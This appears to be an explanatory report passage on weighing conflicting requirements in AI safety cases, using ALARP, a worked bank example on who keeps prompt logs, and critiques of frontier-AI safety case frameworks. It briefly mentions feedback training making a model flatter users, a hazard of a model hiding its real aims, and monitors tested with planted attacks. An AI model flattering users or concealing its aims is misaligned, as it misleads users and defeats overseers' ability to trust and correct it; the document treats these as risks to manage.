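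Suppose a safeguard would lower a system's expected harm from 50 units a year to 40, and $g$ is 3. The company must adopt the safeguard if it costs less than 30 units a year, which is $g$ times the reduction in harm. It must therefore adopt the safeguard at a cost of 25, two and a half times what it saves, but may decline it at 50. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the safeguard at both costs, so ALARP deliberately favours safety.

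Many companies apply the test to one hazard at a time. Menon and colleagues reviewed safety cases from several industries and often found the argument that the whole system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is. This can fail when a measure against one hazard makes another worse. On a submarine, for example, a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. Similarly, realistic military exercises prepare crews for danger but are riskier than daylight exercises. A training team that has to minimise its own risk will choose daylight, even if more people then die on operations. This is the same mistake as taking the strictest rule on each theme without checking how the themes interact.

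ALARP also does not determine who should benefit from a safeguard. Suppose one group faces a risk of 10 and another a risk of 4. One safeguard would lower both risks by 2, and another of the same price would lower only the higher risk, by 4. Either safeguard would leave a total risk of 10. Menon and colleagues call the first choice "fairness in improvement", because both groups gain, and the second "fairness in outcome", because the groups' risks end up closer together. They suggest fairness in outcome when one group bears a disproportionate share of the risk for no good reason.

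### A procedure for deciding

A developer can combine these ideas into a procedure with five steps:

1. List the designs considered, and show that none of them meets every requirement in full.
2. Fix the minimums that nobody may trade away, and drop any design that misses one.
3. Compare the remaining designs on every requirement.
4. State who gains from each design and who bears the loss.
5. Record the accepted loss, the person who owns it, and the event that will reopen the decision.

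The list of alternative designs matters because an apparent conflict between two designs can disappear when someone thinks of a third, as happened when AI providers let customers store their own prompts. Menon and colleagues point out that an ALARP claim already has to justify which alternatives the company searched. The most useful lists also explain why each design failed and what would have to change for it to work, so that a reviewer can later check whether that change has happened.

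Minimums often come from laws and contracts, but sometimes the developer has to work them out. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that looks for wildfires. It must identify 95% of the active fires in its images, and it may not raise more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The system could meet the first limit alone by reporting fires everywhere, or the second alone by reporting none. Developers should set such limits before they know how the design they prefer performs, because otherwise they can choose limits that it already meets.

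When comparing designs, the developer can first discard any that are off the trade-off frontier, much as the EU's necessity test does. Choosing among the rest takes judgement, and the safety case should name the person who made that judgement.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how traditional safety engineering handles remaining risk. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer documents what it has done. For example, training a model on human feedback can make it less likely to give dangerous answers but more likely to flatter users. A risk owner then has to be responsible for deciding whether to accept the increase in flattery and for noticing if it grows.

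The events that reopen a decision should be specific enough that people can't argue about whether they have occurred. For example, "We will reconsider if the monitor catches fewer than 55% of test attacks" is much better than "We will keep this under review." If the people running the system won't have time to weigh the requirements, as in a cockpit, the safety case should instead rank them in advance.

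### A worked example

Suppose a bank wants to use a powerful AI model and has to decide who should keep its prompts. All the figures here are invented. The bank expects four attacks a year in which a criminal uses its account over many sessions, and each attack costs the victims 500 units if nobody catches it. A breach of the logs would cost the people named in them 20,000 units. If a design catches a share $q$ of attacks and has a yearly breach risk of $p$, the expected loss is

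$$4 \times 500 \times (1-q) + 20{,}000 \times p.$$

| Design | Attacks caught | Yearly breach risk | Loss from attacks | Loss from breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider holds the logs | 70% | 2% | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Customer holds the logs | 60% | 0.5% | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Zero retention | 15% | None | 1,700 | 0 | 1,700 |

None of the three designs is best on both detection and privacy, so the two requirements conflict among these designs. If all three meet the legal minimums, customer-held logs have the lowest total. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, the bank could keep provider-held logs only if switching would cost at least 300 units more a year.

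The total doesn't show who bears the loss. Compared with provider-held logs, customer-held logs reduce the loss to people named in the prompts by 300 units a year but increase the loss to victims of attacks by 200. According to Menon and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator accepts such transfers of risk if one risk falls by measurably more than the other rises. This transfer would meet that condition. But the victims may have no connection with the bank, and under the checks that Porter and colleagues propose, the bank would have to show what these people receive in return for the risk.

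Suppose the provider improves its security and halves its breach risk to 1%. Its total falls from 1,000 to 800, and provider-held logs become the best choice if the improvement costs less than 100 units a year.

### What the case has to disclose

The safety case should list each assumption with the value at which the decision would change. A reader who learns only that customer-held logs "scored best" can't tell how easily that result could change. The table gives these values for the example, with one assumption changed at a time.

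| Assumption | Value used | Provider-held logs win if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's yearly breach risk | 2% | Below 1.5% |
| Loss from a breach | 20,000 | Below about 13,300 |
| Attacks a year | 4 | Above 6 |
| Loss from a missed attack | 500 | Above 750 |
| Share caught with customer-held logs | 60% | Below 55% |

Zero retention would be the better design only if attacks were much rarer, with fewer than one every two and a quarter years. A small firm with little to attract criminals, such as a village clinic, might reasonably assume this, so its best design may differ from a bank's.

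The case should also disclose where each figure came from and how strong the evidence is. The difference between catching 60% and 55% of attacks could decide the matter, but the bank would need to observe about 370 attacks to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. At four attacks a year, that would take more than 90 years. The bank would have to plant test attacks instead, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

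A clean record is even weaker evidence that the risk of a breach is low. A provider with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and a customer with a 0.5% yearly risk has a 95% chance. Readers should also know if the risk figure comes from the provider, since the provider may want to hold the logs.

### Values without a common scale

The example measures cyberattacks and lost privacy in the same units, which many people would reject. A developer can compare designs without a common unit. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, imagine a city that wants to replace its diesel buses with self-driving electric vehicles. They compare three fleets on several measures without adding up the results. The table shows some of these results, with access and jobs compared to the current bus service.

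| | Small cars | Small cars and buses | Shared shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon per passenger-kilometre | 45 g | 87 g | 46 g |
| Access for people travelling alone | Much better | Better | No change |
| Access for large families | Much worse | Worse | Better |
| Bus drivers' jobs | Much worse | Worse | Much worse |

An emissions cap of 50 g would rule out the fleet with buses. The shuttles do best on most measures, but drivers lose their jobs and people travelling alone have to share. McDermid and colleagues then look for a remedy for each loss, such as retraining the drivers and adding a few small cars to the fleet. This means the council never has to measure jobs and carbon emissions on a single scale.

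This works well when remedies exist. If the drivers could not retrain, the council would still have to choose between their jobs and everyone else's transport. A table would not settle that choice, but the minutes would at least record that the council had made it.

### Rights and minimums

A right differs from an ordinary loss because other people's gains do not normally justify violating it. If a patient has a right to confidentiality, small benefits to many researchers don't justify a hospital publishing the patient's records. Adding up losses would not capture this difference.

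The procedure treats rights as minimum requirements that an option must meet before it is compared with others. Suppose the bank's clients have a right that no outside company holds their data. This rules out provider-held logs, even after the security improvement gives them the lowest total expected loss. Respecting the right raises expected losses by 100 units a year, and the case should report this figure so that nobody assumes the decision has no downside.

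If two rights conflict so that no design satisfies both, the developer has to either not deploy the system or ask a court or legislature to decide. A developer should also have to cite the law, contract or public commitment behind each minimum, so that it can't present a preference as a right.

### Numbers that look more certain than they are

Figures such as 2% and 0.5% can make guesses look scientific. Menon and colleagues report no consensus on whether an ALARP argument should use the expected risk or the worst credible risk. They also note that a company may do better to pay for a more reliable estimate than for another safeguard.

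Ranges show the uncertainty better than single estimates. If the provider's breach risk could be from 1% to 3%, its total could be from 800 to 1,200. Customer-held logs total 900, which falls inside that range, so the calculation can't decide between the two. It still rules out zero retention, whose total of 1,700 is far above both.

When its estimates are too poor to settle the choice, the bank can ask which mistake it could undo. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether recovery is possible. A bank that starts with customer-held logs can move them to the provider later, but nobody can recall leaked logs. This favours customer-held logs until the estimates improve, though not decisively, because the victims of a missed attack may not recover either.

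### Authors who argue for what they want

The people who write a safety case usually want to use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports one's view, as the main dangers. Habli and colleagues cite the Nimrod Review, the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, as a warning that safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety. An unread case can be worse than none if managers take its existence as proof that someone has checked the system.

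Recording doubts helps, but authors can fill the list with easy ones. A counter-case, in which someone else argues for the opposite conclusion, is a stronger remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend cases that are technically just as sound but start from different values. In the bank's example, a privacy officer could use the same figures to argue for zero retention. The officer might point out that a 2% yearly breach risk means an 18% chance of at least one breach in ten years, and that a single breach would do as much harm as 40 missed attacks. The security team would have to answer this in writing.

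Independent checks matter as much as the argument. According to Stroud, a nuclear safety case for complex technology must have two "legs": evidence that the manufacturer followed best practice, and checks that the manufacturer did not perform. The operator can't count the same technique towards both. In the bank's case, the provider's own tests of its monitor would belong to the first leg, and an outsider's planted attacks would belong to the second.

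When safety requirements conflict, outsiders should check the list of designs the developer compared and the minimums it set, as well as the test results. A developer can get the answer it wants by leaving a rival design off the list or by setting a minimum that only its own design meets. The people who lose out from the decision have the best reason to look for such omissions, so they or their representatives should see the list before the developer decides. Outside reviewers may depend on the developer's goodwill, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions. This is a reason to have a regulator choose the reviewers.

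### Safety cases for the most capable AI models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks for managing severe risks. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers working on these cases have taken the name from safety engineering but neglected much of the method. They object mainly to the researchers' focus on the decision to deploy. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They warn that safety cases written at the end of development can become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

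This criticism matters for conflicting requirements because early decisions determine which designs are still available later. Suppose a developer chooses an architecture that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. By the time the developer writes a safety case for release, a design with readable reasoning may no longer be practical, and the conflict between performance and oversight will look harder to avoid than it was. Developers should therefore start listing possible designs at the beginning of development.

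Feakins and colleagues also question the narrow range of harms that safety cases cover. One influential proposal counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which excludes harms such as psychological damage from a flattering chatbot. But Feakins and colleagues' own sample case has a single top claim, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and covers two hazards, a model that hides its real aims and one that helps with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. A developer could satisfy that claim while greatly reducing privacy, and the case would not show it. The paper's advice on owning and documenting risks is useful once someone has chosen between requirements, but its main argument gives no procedure for choosing.

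Their use of ALARP also fails if a loss is treated as infinite. They observe that a catastrophe that ended humanity would seem infinitely severe, so that even a negligible chance of it would overwhelm any risk assessment, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. But under the formula above, an infinite loss makes any measure that lowers its probability compulsory, whatever finite sacrifice the measure involves, including the complete loss of users' privacy. A developer needs a finite estimate of the loss or an agreed maximum probability before ALARP can limit which measures are required.

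In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable safety case templates based on a review of 112 studies. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence a case may contain, and offer patterns for common problems, such as judging a system when nobody knows the right answers or updating a case when the model changes. They tried the approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

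The templates take into account that AI safety cases must accommodate "multiple, sometimes inconsistent, decision criteria". Trade-offs fit within their categories, which include comparative arguments (judging a system against an alternative) and normative arguments (appealing to values or rules). But classifying an argument doesn't determine how much privacy a bank should give up to catch one more attack. A developer that used the templates would still need to set its minimums, compare its designs and state who bears the loss.

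The templates could be most useful after the decision. Lee and colleagues note that when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, which can invalidate the evidence in the company's safety case. The bank could therefore add any change of model to its list of events that reopen the decision, and rerun its planted attacks before relying on the old detection rate.
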